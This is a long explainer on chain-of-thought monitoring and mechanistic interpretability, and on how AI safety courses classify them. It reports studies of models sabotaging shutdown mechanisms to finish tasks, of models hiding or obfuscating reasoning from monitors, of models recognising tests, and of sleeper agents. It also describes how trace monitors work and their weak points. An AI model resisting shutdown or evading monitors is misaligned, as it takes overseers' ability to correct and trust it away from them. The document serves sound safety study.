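# Teaching chain-of-thought monitoring as a form of interpretability

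## What a reasoning trace is, and what lies inside the model

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its final answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads traces to detect a specified property, such as cheating on a task. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal activations and weights, which are arrays of numbers, to find which computations produce its behaviour. Many AI safety courses teach the two together as ways of seeing how a model thinks, although they examine different material. How the text of a trace relates to the activations and weights is still an open research problem.

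### Tokens, passes and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. To produce one new token, the model runs a forward pass over the text so far. It converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer then updates the vector at every position, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The model then uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. The vectors computed during a pass are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the learned numbers that determine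 how each layer transforms its input, stay the same after training.

In a Transformer, information travels up through the layers and forward from earlier positions to later ones. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only when the model writes a token. The lower layers therefore cannot use a result computed near the top until the model writes it out, after which it enters the next pass at the bottom and every layer can use it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as a form of working memory, and argues that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a Transformer must pass through the trace at some point.

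That argument is about architecture, and its conclusion is weaker than it may seem. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the vector that produced it. Korbak and colleagues also grant that a model could in principle use its tokens with meanings no reader could decode. They expect current models to use ordinary language because pretraining on human text strongly inclines them to use words as people do. Even when some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, other relevant reasoning may not appear there. Multi-step reasoning that a model does in its activations without writing it down is called latent reasoning.

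### Reasoning models and their training

Researchers first got traces by prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning. A reasoning model is a model trained to write an extended trace before it answers or acts. Much of that training is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each with a trace and an answer. A checker scores only the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable, including the tokens of their traces, even if nobody has read those traces.

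Korbak and colleagues compare traces under this regime with activations. Training supervises neither directly, but shapes both through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. Both may therefore hold information that a developer penalises in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. This doesn't apply to a trace that a researcher prompts from a non-reasoning model, because that trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes. The comparison comes from a position paper and describes an idealised case. Actual training runs can put pressure on the trace in other ways.

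A reasoning trace is text that the model produces token by token, the same way it produces its final answer. Ronacher, a software developer, illustrates this on his blog with the output format of gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has released. In that format, one marker opens an "analysis" channel, which contains ordinary text, and another marker opens the channel for the final answer. A parser then sends the text in each channel to a different place.

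### How a monitor works

Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a reasoning model's trace, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. Earlier work mostly used a language model that was less capable than the monitored model and was prompted for the task without being trained for it. The developer can block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or examine the case more closely. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

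*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors. In one experiment, a reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions, and some versions of the questions added a false cue that an expert endorsed a wrong option. The monitor, GPT-5.4, received the question, the trace, the model's final answer and the correct answer. It then classified each case as changed or unchanged, depending on whether it judged that the model had switched to the wrong option under the cue.

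The other experiment, on security flaws in computer code, used a jury of three OpenAI models as the monitor. Each juror received the code, the reasoning model's trace, its final answer and a reference answer, then recorded whether a vulnerability exists, what type it is, and whether an attacker could exploit it. A majority vote settled each point, and a fixed rule combined the results into one verdict, rating the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers compared these verdicts with labels from human reviewers.

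Both experiments gave the monitor the right answer, which a monitor watching a deployed model usually lacks. Li and colleagues call the jury's conditions deliberately generous. Each monitor judged one specified property from text, without access to activations, and would not have reported on any property its instructions left out.

### The main mechanistic methods

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text or the task. Li and colleagues, for instance, averaged each layer's activations over the first 256 tokens of a trace and trained probes to predict whether the trace contained a step such as following data through a program. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

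Activation patching is an experiment on cause and effect. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen place, and measures how far the output moves. Li and colleagues patched activations from a clean question into the run with the misleading expert cue and calculated

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted),

where m is the margin by which the model favours the correct option over the hinted one. A value of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and a value of 1 that it restored the whole of the clean margin.

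A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large dictionary of "features", with only a few features active at a time. Researchers hope that single features correspond to recognisable concepts, which the raw numbers in a vector seldom do. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is an interpretation. The rebuilt vector also never matches the original exactly.

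An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output on one prompt. Its nodes are features of this kind, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and finally to the chosen token. Researchers usually compute the graph on a simplified stand-in for the model, so they check the graph's main paths by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

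### One calculation, two objects

A small sum makes the difference between the two kinds of material concrete. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning text that comes back uses Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats:

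1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. A monitor, or any person who can divide, can check the three lines.

Suppose the model that produced a trace like this has 48 layers, each with a vector of 5,000 numbers per token. That makes 240,000 activations for each token, and about twelve million for a trace of fifty tokens. None of them has a label, and none simply contains the number 147. To find out whether the model represents the first remainder, and at which layer, a researcher would have to train a probe on many similar problems. The researcher could also test whether the final 21 is already recoverable from the activations while the model is still writing the first line, which the three lines of text can't show. If it were, the later lines might contribute less to the answer than a reader would suppose.

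Experiments on the text also differ from experiments on the activations. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and the first remainder in computing it is 147. If 1078 replaces 1071, the first remainder is 154, which divides 462 exactly, so the greatest common divisor is 154. Someone with access only to the text could keep the original problem, change 147 to 154 in the first line, and see whether the model goes on to answer 154 or corrects itself and answers 21. This tests whether the later steps depend on the written remainder. Someone with access to the activations could leave the text unchanged, copy activations from the 1078 run into the 1071 run at one layer, and see whether the model then writes 154. This tests where the model holds the number before writing it.

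### Four levels of access

The three lines in the example are a summary of what the Claude model wrote, and Anthropic states that a different model does the summarising. Li and colleagues sort what an observer may see into four access tiers, ordered by distance from the computation.

| Access tier | What the observer sees | What the step to this tier can lose or add |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations, attention patterns, causal pathways | Starting point |
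| II. Raw trace | The reasoning tokens as the model generated them | Loses whatever the model computed without writing it |
| III. Processed trace | A summary or a filtered or compressed version | Can lose hedging, backtracking and self-correction; can add overstated coherence or unsupported claims |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or report | May serve clarity, company policy or persuasion ahead of fidelity |

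The losses between the raw trace and its summary matter most for monitoring. Suppose the model first divided wrongly, then detected the error and started again. The raw trace would show the error and the correction, while a tidy summary might show three correct lines. A monitor that has to judge the model's confidence would lose its best evidence. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. They experimented only on activations and raw traces and left the gaps further down the table to future work, so the entries for the two lower tiers are reasoned expectations, not measurements.

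### What developers now show

Most people who read "the model's reasoning" in a commercial product are reading the third tier. As of late November 2026, Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Its recent models leave the reasoning text empty by default, and developers have to request a summary. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer sends back in later turns so that the model can continue from it. Customers pay for all the reasoning tokens, including those they can't see.

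OpenAI follows much the same policy. It does not expose raw reasoning tokens, it supplies a summary only on request, and it passes earlier reasoning back to the model in a form the customer cannot read. Hidden reasoning can make up most of the model's output. A usage example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of the same guide, shows 1,024 reasoning tokens in an output of 1,186. According to its September 2026 guide to the Gemini models, Google likewise charges for the full thoughts and returns only summaries, which developers must switch on.

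The companies have given more than one reason for withholding raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's current guide also mentions safeguards against distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's output. That concern dates back to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted "competitive advantage", one of OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the raw reasoning, as a reference to preventing distillation. He objected as a developer for whom "interpretability and transparency are everything", using "interpretability" to mean access to a trace.

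According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries. Some developers still release the raw text. DeepSeek's interface returns the chain of thought in a separate field next to the answer, as described in its *Thinking Mode*. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that host its open-weight models to include the raw trace unless the customer excludes it, though OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer this. With open weights, researchers can also run the model on their own machines and record its activations. Li and colleagues used open-weight models from DeepSeek and the QwQ series because they needed the first two tiers together.

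## Where courses place chain-of-thought monitoring

Several AI safety courses use "interpretability" almost as broadly as Willison did, and assign papers on chain-of-thought traces in the same unit as papers on probes and sparse autoencoders. Others put the same papers on traces under oversight, the part of a course about how people supervise AI systems. The courses and textbook below are examples with public syllabuses or contents, mostly from 2025 and 2026, so they can't show which arrangement is more common.

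### Under interpretability

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has a unit called "Understanding AI" in its technical course. *Interpretability in practice*, an undated page from that unit, allots an hour to five resources. The first is an introduction to probes, and the second is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in which Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring as an addition to existing safety methods. The next three cover model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them), probes for hallucination, and an audit of a model with a hidden objective.

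Most of these resources are about detecting something, such as a false statement or a concealed goal. Listed among them, monitoring looks like another detector, which fairly describes its use. But the list could also leave a student thinking that a monitor and a probe examine the same material, and with about twelve minutes per resource, there is little time to correct that misunderstanding.

Chenhao Tan's spring 2026 course on language models at the University of Chicago (UChicago) takes longer to reach chain of thought. Its interpretability block first spends five sessions on the inside of the network, from attention to sparse autoencoders. The next session, "Chain of Thought" on 13 April, has three readings: Turpin and colleagues (2023) on explanations that leave out what influenced an answer, Baker and colleagues (2025) on monitoring for misbehaviour and how training can lead models to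 hide it, and Korbak and colleagues. UChicago's *Course roadmap*, from the slides for the first lecture, also puts the topic under interpretability.

Tan could have put these papers in the session on scalable oversight nine days later, which covers the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. That session is in the alignment block, and its readings are mainly about debate between models, with no paper on traces. The schedule doesn't explain the choice. A student who meets the trace straight after sparse autoencoders could easily take it for the next level up, where the features from the previous session appear as sentences. The paper by Turpin and colleagues, first on the reading list, is a useful check on that idea.

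In the 2026 syllabus for Northeastern University's seminar *Actionable Interpretability*, the first part deals mostly with mechanistic methods. The 4 February class on chain of thought falls between a class on circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out a task) and one on methods for describing activations in words. One assigned paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), warns that traces can mislead as explanations, and gives the example of a model that answers yes to any question about prime numbers, whatever its trace contains. The other reading examines the mechanisms at work inside a model while it writes a trace.

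Northeastern's reading list includes nothing on monitoring a trace for misbehaviour. The 4 February class treats the trace as a possible explanation and gives students reasons to doubt it. A week later, the seminar covers "interpretability illusions", cases in which an analysis of a model's internals misled the researchers. Students encounter doubts about both kinds of evidence within three classes, so they are less likely to conclude that activations are reliable and only the text is unreliable.

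### Under oversight and control

MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, runs a fellowship that teaches interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring a week apart. The week 5 page, *Control & Scalable Oversight*, orders its topics by increasingly pessimistic assumptions about the model. It starts with ways to help people judge work that is too complex for them to check directly, then covers chain-of-thought monitoring as a form of oversight available today. It ends with AI control, which aims to prevent catastrophe even if the model is trying to subvert its safeguards. Fellows should be able to explain why monitoring is "a promising but fragile safety opportunity". Their core reading includes the Korbak paper that BlueDot and Chicago place under interpretability.

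Where a course places chain-of-thought monitoring affects what students are likely to ask about a trace. In an interpretability unit, they would naturally ask about faithfulness, which is whether the trace correctly reports the factors that produced the answer. In a week on control, they would ask about monitorability, which is how accurately a given monitor can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour from its input. A trace that describes the computation poorly can still help a supervisor catch cheating, provided that the cheating shows in the trace.

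Traces have a different role the following week, as something that interpretability research can show to be misleading. MAIA's *Interpretability & Evals* covers attribution graphs, probes and other ways of examining a model's internals, and fellows should be able to name at least one finding about a frontier model. The suggested examples include unfaithful chains of thought and a model's unstated awareness that someone is testing it.

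MAIA also includes mechanistic work in week 5. An Anthropic study on using simple probes to catch "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour, is recommended reading in both weeks. A probe that detects deception is as much an oversight tool as a monitor that reads text. The methods in week 5 share the purpose of supervising a model, whether they examine its text or its internals.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), makes a similar division. Its chapter on scalable oversight covers debate, splitting large tasks into smaller ones, and "externalized reasoning oversight", which means supervising the reasoning that a model writes out.

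CeSIA's section on chain-of-thought monitoring sets three conditions for relying on written reasoning. The reasoning must be causally responsible for the conclusion, not a rationalisation after the fact; complete, with no critical step missing; and straightforward, with no hidden messages or deceptive encoding. These conditions are demanding and mostly concern faithfulness, so although the Atlas files the method under oversight, it holds the written reasoning to the standard of an explanation. The chapter's overview describes chain of thought more loosely, as a way to make models "think out loud" and their reasoning transparent, and leaves out the conditions.

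The Atlas has a separate chapter on interpretability, by Salle and Segerie (2024), about the inner workings of networks. Its opening section, CeSIA's *What is Interpretability?*, concentrates on mechanistic interpretability and names three other approaches: looking for high-level concepts inside the model, following how its abilities and representations develop during training, and studying inputs and outputs without looking inside. Reading a trace isn't among them. This may be partly because Salle and Segerie last updated the chapter in November 2024, when reasoning models were new and eight months before the Korbak paper appeared.

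### Mixed placements and omissions

ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical AI safety work through coding exercises, covers the subject in an exercise set called "Reasoning Model Interpretability" but places the set in a new chapter on alignment science. The exercises on probes and attribution graphs stay in the interpretability chapter. *New ARENA material*, the early 2026 post announcing the set, explains that the new chapter takes its name and much of its material from Anthropic's alignment science blog. The placement may therefore reflect where ARENA found its exercises more than any theory of what a reasoning trace is.

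The exercises connect the study of text and internals more closely than any of the reading lists do. Students replicate *Thought Anchors*, a study of which steps in a trace matter most to the answer. They have the model rewrite one chunk of a trace and see how the rest changes. They then study and alter the model's attention patterns, which govern how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. Students thus apply both kinds of experiment from the greatest-common-divisor example, on the text and on the internals, to a single question, which gives them a concrete sense of how the two differ. The exercises don't appear to include building a monitor, so they teach students to analyze traces more than to use them for oversight.

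A course can also cover interpretability at length without discussing chain-of-thought traces. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) sets out fifteen weeks of graduate reading on circuits, steering, causal methods and the limits of the field, but no week is about chain of thought. The closest material is a paper in the last week on language models that write deceptive explanations to fool an automated interpretability system. *Interpretability*, a February 2026 lecture for a course on natural language processing, sorts the field by whether a researcher asks what the model does, what it knows, or how it computes. Its examples include red teaming, probes and circuits, but not traces. Traces would be hard to place in this scheme because a monitor uses them to answer a question about what the model does, while their text reads like an explanation of how the model computes.

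### Barak's intermediate category

Courses can also organise the field by how much access the researcher has to the model. Stanford (2024) scheduled a class called "Full Access: Inner Interpretability Methods" for 24 October and one called "What If I Have A Black Box?" for 7 November. Chain-of-thought traces don't clearly fit either category, because they are model output but developers often withhold them.

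Boaz Barak, who teaches AI safety at Harvard and also works at OpenAI, places methods that use the chain of thought between white-box and black-box methods. His July 2025 post for prospective students, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, lists questions the course might take up, including one about ways to understand why a model gives the outputs it does. He divides these into white-box methods, which use a model's internals, black-box methods, which use only its inputs and ordinary outputs, and intermediate methods, which use "privileged outputs" such as the chain of thought. He also asks whether white-box methods can achieve anything that black-box methods can't.

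This is one line in a long list, and Barak warned that the course would probably not cover many of the items. It is still a helpful way to introduce the subject, because it classifies the trace by who can see it and leaves open how accurate it is. It fits the raw trace better than it fits the summaries most commercial customers receive.

The schedule of Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists chain of thought in the 6 November session on interpretability, alongside activations, sparse autoencoders and black-box models. The guests included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, both known for work on model internals, and Bowen Baker of OpenAI, who led the monitoring study that Chicago assigns. This line-up would suggest to a student that interpretability is one field with several sources of evidence, but it doesn't show how far the speakers would have agreed.

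| Course or textbook | Date | Where traces appear | Taught alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Undated | "Interpretability in practice" | Probes, model organisms, auditing |
| UChicago | Spring 2026 | Interpretability block | Sparse autoencoders, interpretability for science |
| Northeastern University | Spring 2026 | Methods in interpretability | Circuits, verbal descriptions of activations |
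| Harvard | Autumn 2025 | Interpretability session | Activations, sparse autoencoders, black-box models |
| MAIA | Undated | Control and scalable oversight; again under interpretability as a finding | Debate, AI control |
| Grey and colleagues | 2024 | Scalable oversight chapter | Task decomposition, debate |
| *New ARENA material* | Early 2026 | Alignment science chapter | Emergent misalignment, persona vectors |
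| UC Berkeley | Spring 2026 | No session | Not applicable |

### What happened in one classroom

A syllabus records what an instructor planned to assign and in what order, but not what the instructor said about the readings or what anyone learned from them. A lecturer could, for example, spend an entire "interpretability" class explaining why a reasoning trace doesn't show the model's computation. Chicago opens its lectures with short quizzes on the readings, but the schedule doesn't include the answers.

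Harvard's course left more of a record, because students posted notes after each class. Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang wrote up the first week, in September 2025. One reading, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly through safety-critical work, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret. This led the class to debate whether seeing the text a language model produces is a kind of interpretability mechanism. The argument in favour was that a chain of thought lets people check the reasoning behind an answer, as when a doctor or patient wants to confirm a diagnosis. The argument against was that apparently logical steps may persuade people to accept flawed reasoning and spend less time verifying it. The notes don't record a conclusion.

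Both arguments are about the reader. A doctor can check a diagnostic argument on its merits even if the model reached the diagnosis by another route. The worry about overtrust concerns plausibility, meaning how convincing a trace is as an explanation, regardless of what produced the answer. Neither argument shows whether the text reports the model's actual reasons. The students raise that issue elsewhere in the same notes, in a list of ways AI could fail. They warn that if a scheming model reasons in its activations or writes an unfaithful trace, people may not know what it is really thinking.

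Three of the nineteen final projects listed for Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) are directly about the reliability of traces. In one, students tested whether models mention hints planted in a question. In another, they looked for measurable signs that a trace had become unfit for monitoring. In the third, on obfuscation, they noted that people often rely on chain-of-thought prompting as a "glass box" for interpretability, and concluded that monitoring is "fundamentally brittle". These students did not accept the trace as a transparent view of the model, but they chose their own topics, so their scepticism is weak evidence about what the rest of the class believed.

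## In what sense reading a trace is interpretability

Courses disagree about where traces belong partly because researchers use "interpretability" in more than one sense. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda defined his field as using a model's internals to understand it, which excludes traces because they are output.

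Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, defines "mechanistic" and "interpretability" separately. "Mechanistic" work uses weights and activations, and "interpretability" work aims to understand or explain a model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability does both. The paper loosely uses "model internals" for work that uses activations for another purpose, such as steering or monitoring a model. Explaining behaviour without the internals is "black box interpretability", and the paper's simplest example is reading the chain of thought. Barak instead put the trace between black-box and white-box methods, because it is an output that outsiders often can't see.

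*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" more narrowly, to mean the feasibility of getting faithful explanations of a model. A faithful explanation identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. A trace that misreports the causes would not qualify, even if it helps somebody.

Some researchers go further and use "interpretability" only for reverse-engineering a network's mechanisms. Google DeepMind considers this too restrictive, and points out that it would also exclude sparse autoencoders, since they describe representations, with a good deal of error, rather than mechanisms. A course that adopted this definition would have to drop much of its interpretability unit as well as the traces.

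The case for teaching trace reading as a form of interpretability rests on three claims: reading traces helps explain why models act as they do, the trace is part of the computation on hard tasks, and researchers should start with the simplest method that works.

### Reading a trace helps explain behaviour

Nanda's team supports this claim with a case that looked like self-preservation. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works in a simulated computer terminal and runs a command to fetch each problem. The third problem arrives with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down. The model hasn't submitted any answers by then, so it will fail the task if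 it requests the next problem. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version of the test and counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance.

With no advance warning, the model complied with shutdown in 7% of episodes. When the instructions warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. The researchers then read the traces from the episodes that still failed. In each one, the model wrote that it needed to finish the maths task, or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them.

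To test the idea, the researchers rewrote the instructions to put shutdown ahead of everything else, and compliance reached 100%. It stayed there when they told the model that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown notice came only after the model had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the clarified instructions, over 500 episodes. The rewrite also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands in a mistaken attempt to accept a shutdown. That correction may account for some of the last 16 percentage points.

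The researchers formed their hypothesis by reading the traces of a frontier model, on which white-box methods would have required a lot of resources. They tested it by changing the prompt, and the results would support the hypothesis even if the traces were inaccurate. This is a good reply to the usual objection that a trace may be plausible without reporting the real cause, but it depends on having such a test in addition to reading the traces.

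The results of the prompt test could also be explained in more than one way. One commenter on the post accepted the results but preferred a different explanation: the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but doesn't find this compelling enough to override an explicit order. A defender of the study replied that avoiding shutdown to finish the present task is much narrower than a general tendency to self-preservation, and that the narrow version explains everything observed. Both agreed on what the model wrote and did, so reading more of the same traces would probably not settle whether such a narrow reason is an early form of a general one.

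Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to judge the traces and had people check a sample of its verdicts. It found that the model raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant traces from the version without a warning, and in 89% of those from the version with one. Treating the situation as a puzzle is not quite the same as being unable to rank instructions, though both may be true of the model.

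Other experiments show limits to this explanation. Palisade's post, *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in OpenAI's models but didn't end it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, that wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports, from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. If uncertainty about priority fully explained the resistance, one would expect the opposite. "Confusion about instructions" is a well-supported explanation of what Gemini did in one environment, but Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have ruled out a mild preference for self-preservation.

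### The trace is part of the computation

If Korbak and colleagues are right that long serial reasoning has to pass through the trace, a person reading the trace sees part of the reasoning itself. Barez and colleagues describe this view as an alternative to their own. They write that its supporters value the trace because it "is the forward pass" in a form people can read, not because it matches some hidden process.

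Experiments with filler tokens are the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce meaningless tokens, such as rows of dots, before answering. They also cite work in which models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Every extra token gives the model another forward pass, in which it can compute something useful whatever the token is. A long trace could therefore improve an answer even if its words hardly mattered.

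Changing the words in a trace is one way to find out whether they matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors*, mainly with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The twenty traces averaged 144 sentences.

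For each sentence, the researchers cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times, so that it usually wrote something else in that place. They also let the model continue 100 times with the original sentence kept. Each set of runs gives a distribution of final answers. If the replacement merely paraphrases the original, comparing the distributions reveals little, so the researchers kept only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a model that measures the similarity of sentences. The importance of a sentence S is then

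importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where T is the replacement, T ≉ S means that it differs in meaning from S, A′ is the final answer after the replacement, and A is the final answer after the original. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical.

Sentences that set a plan, express doubt or backtrack scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, instead finds the largest shifts after calculations. The disagreement makes sense if an earlier plan has already determined the calculation, because the model would then reach it anyway and replacing one sentence of it would change little.

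One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that ended in the right answer, 19, steadily fell. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point misses the change completely, because the model had chosen a good method but hadn't yet carried it out.

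On problems like these, the meaning of what the model writes affects the answer it reaches, and extra passes can't be the whole explanation. The evidence comes mostly from one fairly small model, on problems chosen because their outcome was uncertain, where a single sentence is most likely to make a difference. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that they haven't fully dealt with cases where several routes lead to the same answer.

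A trace can also be part of a computation without describing it. In the greatest-common-divisor example, the model may well use the written remainder, 147, in its next line, but the text doesn't show how the model arrived at that number. Sentence 13 likewise influences everything after it but doesn't show why the model changed course there and not five sentences earlier. Barez and colleagues call a trace "causal" if its steps measurably affect later steps and the answer, and treat this as a weaker property than faithfulness. Resampling can show that a trace is causal in roughly this sense, but not that it mentions every factor that mattered.

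### Starting with the simplest method

Google DeepMind's rule for choosing tools, which it calls "method minimalism", is to try prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought first, and to use more complex methods only when these fail. The rule is part of a larger change of direction by Nanda's team, which has given up on completely reverse-engineering networks because it found the results disappointing. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the problems it expects with future AI.

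The team's main example involves activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found a rate of 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them. Google DeepMind concludes from cases like this and the shutdown study that working with internals is not inherently more rigorous than working with text.

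This is sound advice about choosing tools, but it doesn't establish what kind of tool a trace is. The team more or less concedes this when it asks whether its programme is really mechanistic interpretability, answers that it is "something broader", and calls the name unimportant. The name may not matter to a research team, but in a course, a unit's title is one of the few clues beginners have about what sort of evidence the readings contain. Method minimalism is a reason to teach trace reading and probes to the same students, perhaps in the same week, but not to treat their results as interchangeable.

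*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, and that the pragmatic approach does neither properly. Most of that dispute concerns research strategy, but part of it bears on the definition of interpretability. If a method counts as successful whenever it scores well on a task, its success doesn't show that it is interpretability.

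The team's own definitions raise a similar problem. The team files probes that monitor a model under "model internals" and not under interpretability, because their purpose isn't to explain anything. By the same reasoning, an automated monitor that reads traces and flags cheating belongs with standard machine learning. The broad definition of interpretability clearly covers a researcher who reads Gemini's traces to find out why it avoided shutdown. Applied strictly, though, it doesn't cover chain-of-thought monitoring, which courses file under interpretability. Google DeepMind doesn't draw this conclusion, and monitoring and explanation overlap in practice, since a flag usually leads somebody to ask why the model acted as it did.

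Nanda's team reasonably answers the charge that proxy tasks neglect understanding by pointing out that a task can test it directly. For instance, researchers might have to uncover a goal that someone else has trained into a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team also warns against tests that are too easy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark full of them but fail against real strategic deception. This mistake is especially likely with trace monitors, because they find explicit admissions most easily.

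Knowing whether ambitious reverse-engineering will eventually succeed wouldn't do much to settle the definition of interpretability. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't expect anything else to do so either. If a method had to explain a network completely to count as interpretability, no current method would count. Barez and colleagues accept even an idealised explanation, provided it gets the important causes right.

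### Text or activations, reading or intervention

The rival definitions are based on a method's purpose or the accuracy of its results. It is also useful to sort methods by what the researcher examines and what the researcher does to it.

| | Reading | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | Trace monitoring; reading Gemini's traces for a hypothesis | Resampling sentences (Bogdan and colleagues); rewriting Gemini's instructions |
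| **Activations** | Linear probes; methods that turn activations into words | Activation patching; removing or swapping concepts inside the model |

A trace monitor can find a statement that had no influence on the answer, just as a probe can find information that the model never uses. Resampling is more like activation patching than monitoring, because in both resampling and patching the researcher changes one thing and measures what follows. Bogdan and colleagues explain that standard mechanistic methods, which mostly examine a single forward pass, are too fine-grained for models that read their own output, so they used the sentence as their unit. The paper's announcement, quoted in *I'm very excited about our vision for "mech interp" of CoT* (2025), kept the term "mech interp" but put it in quotation marks.

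Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's internals. They found that some attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier positions, concentrate on a few sentences, again mostly ones about plans and doubts. They then blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The researchers consider that substantial because resampling is noisy and also measures indirect effects. But it leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a student shouldn't assume that an experiment on the text can replace one on the activations.

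Methods that turn activations into words are the hardest to classify, since what they produce looks like a trace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduce the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation vector into a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

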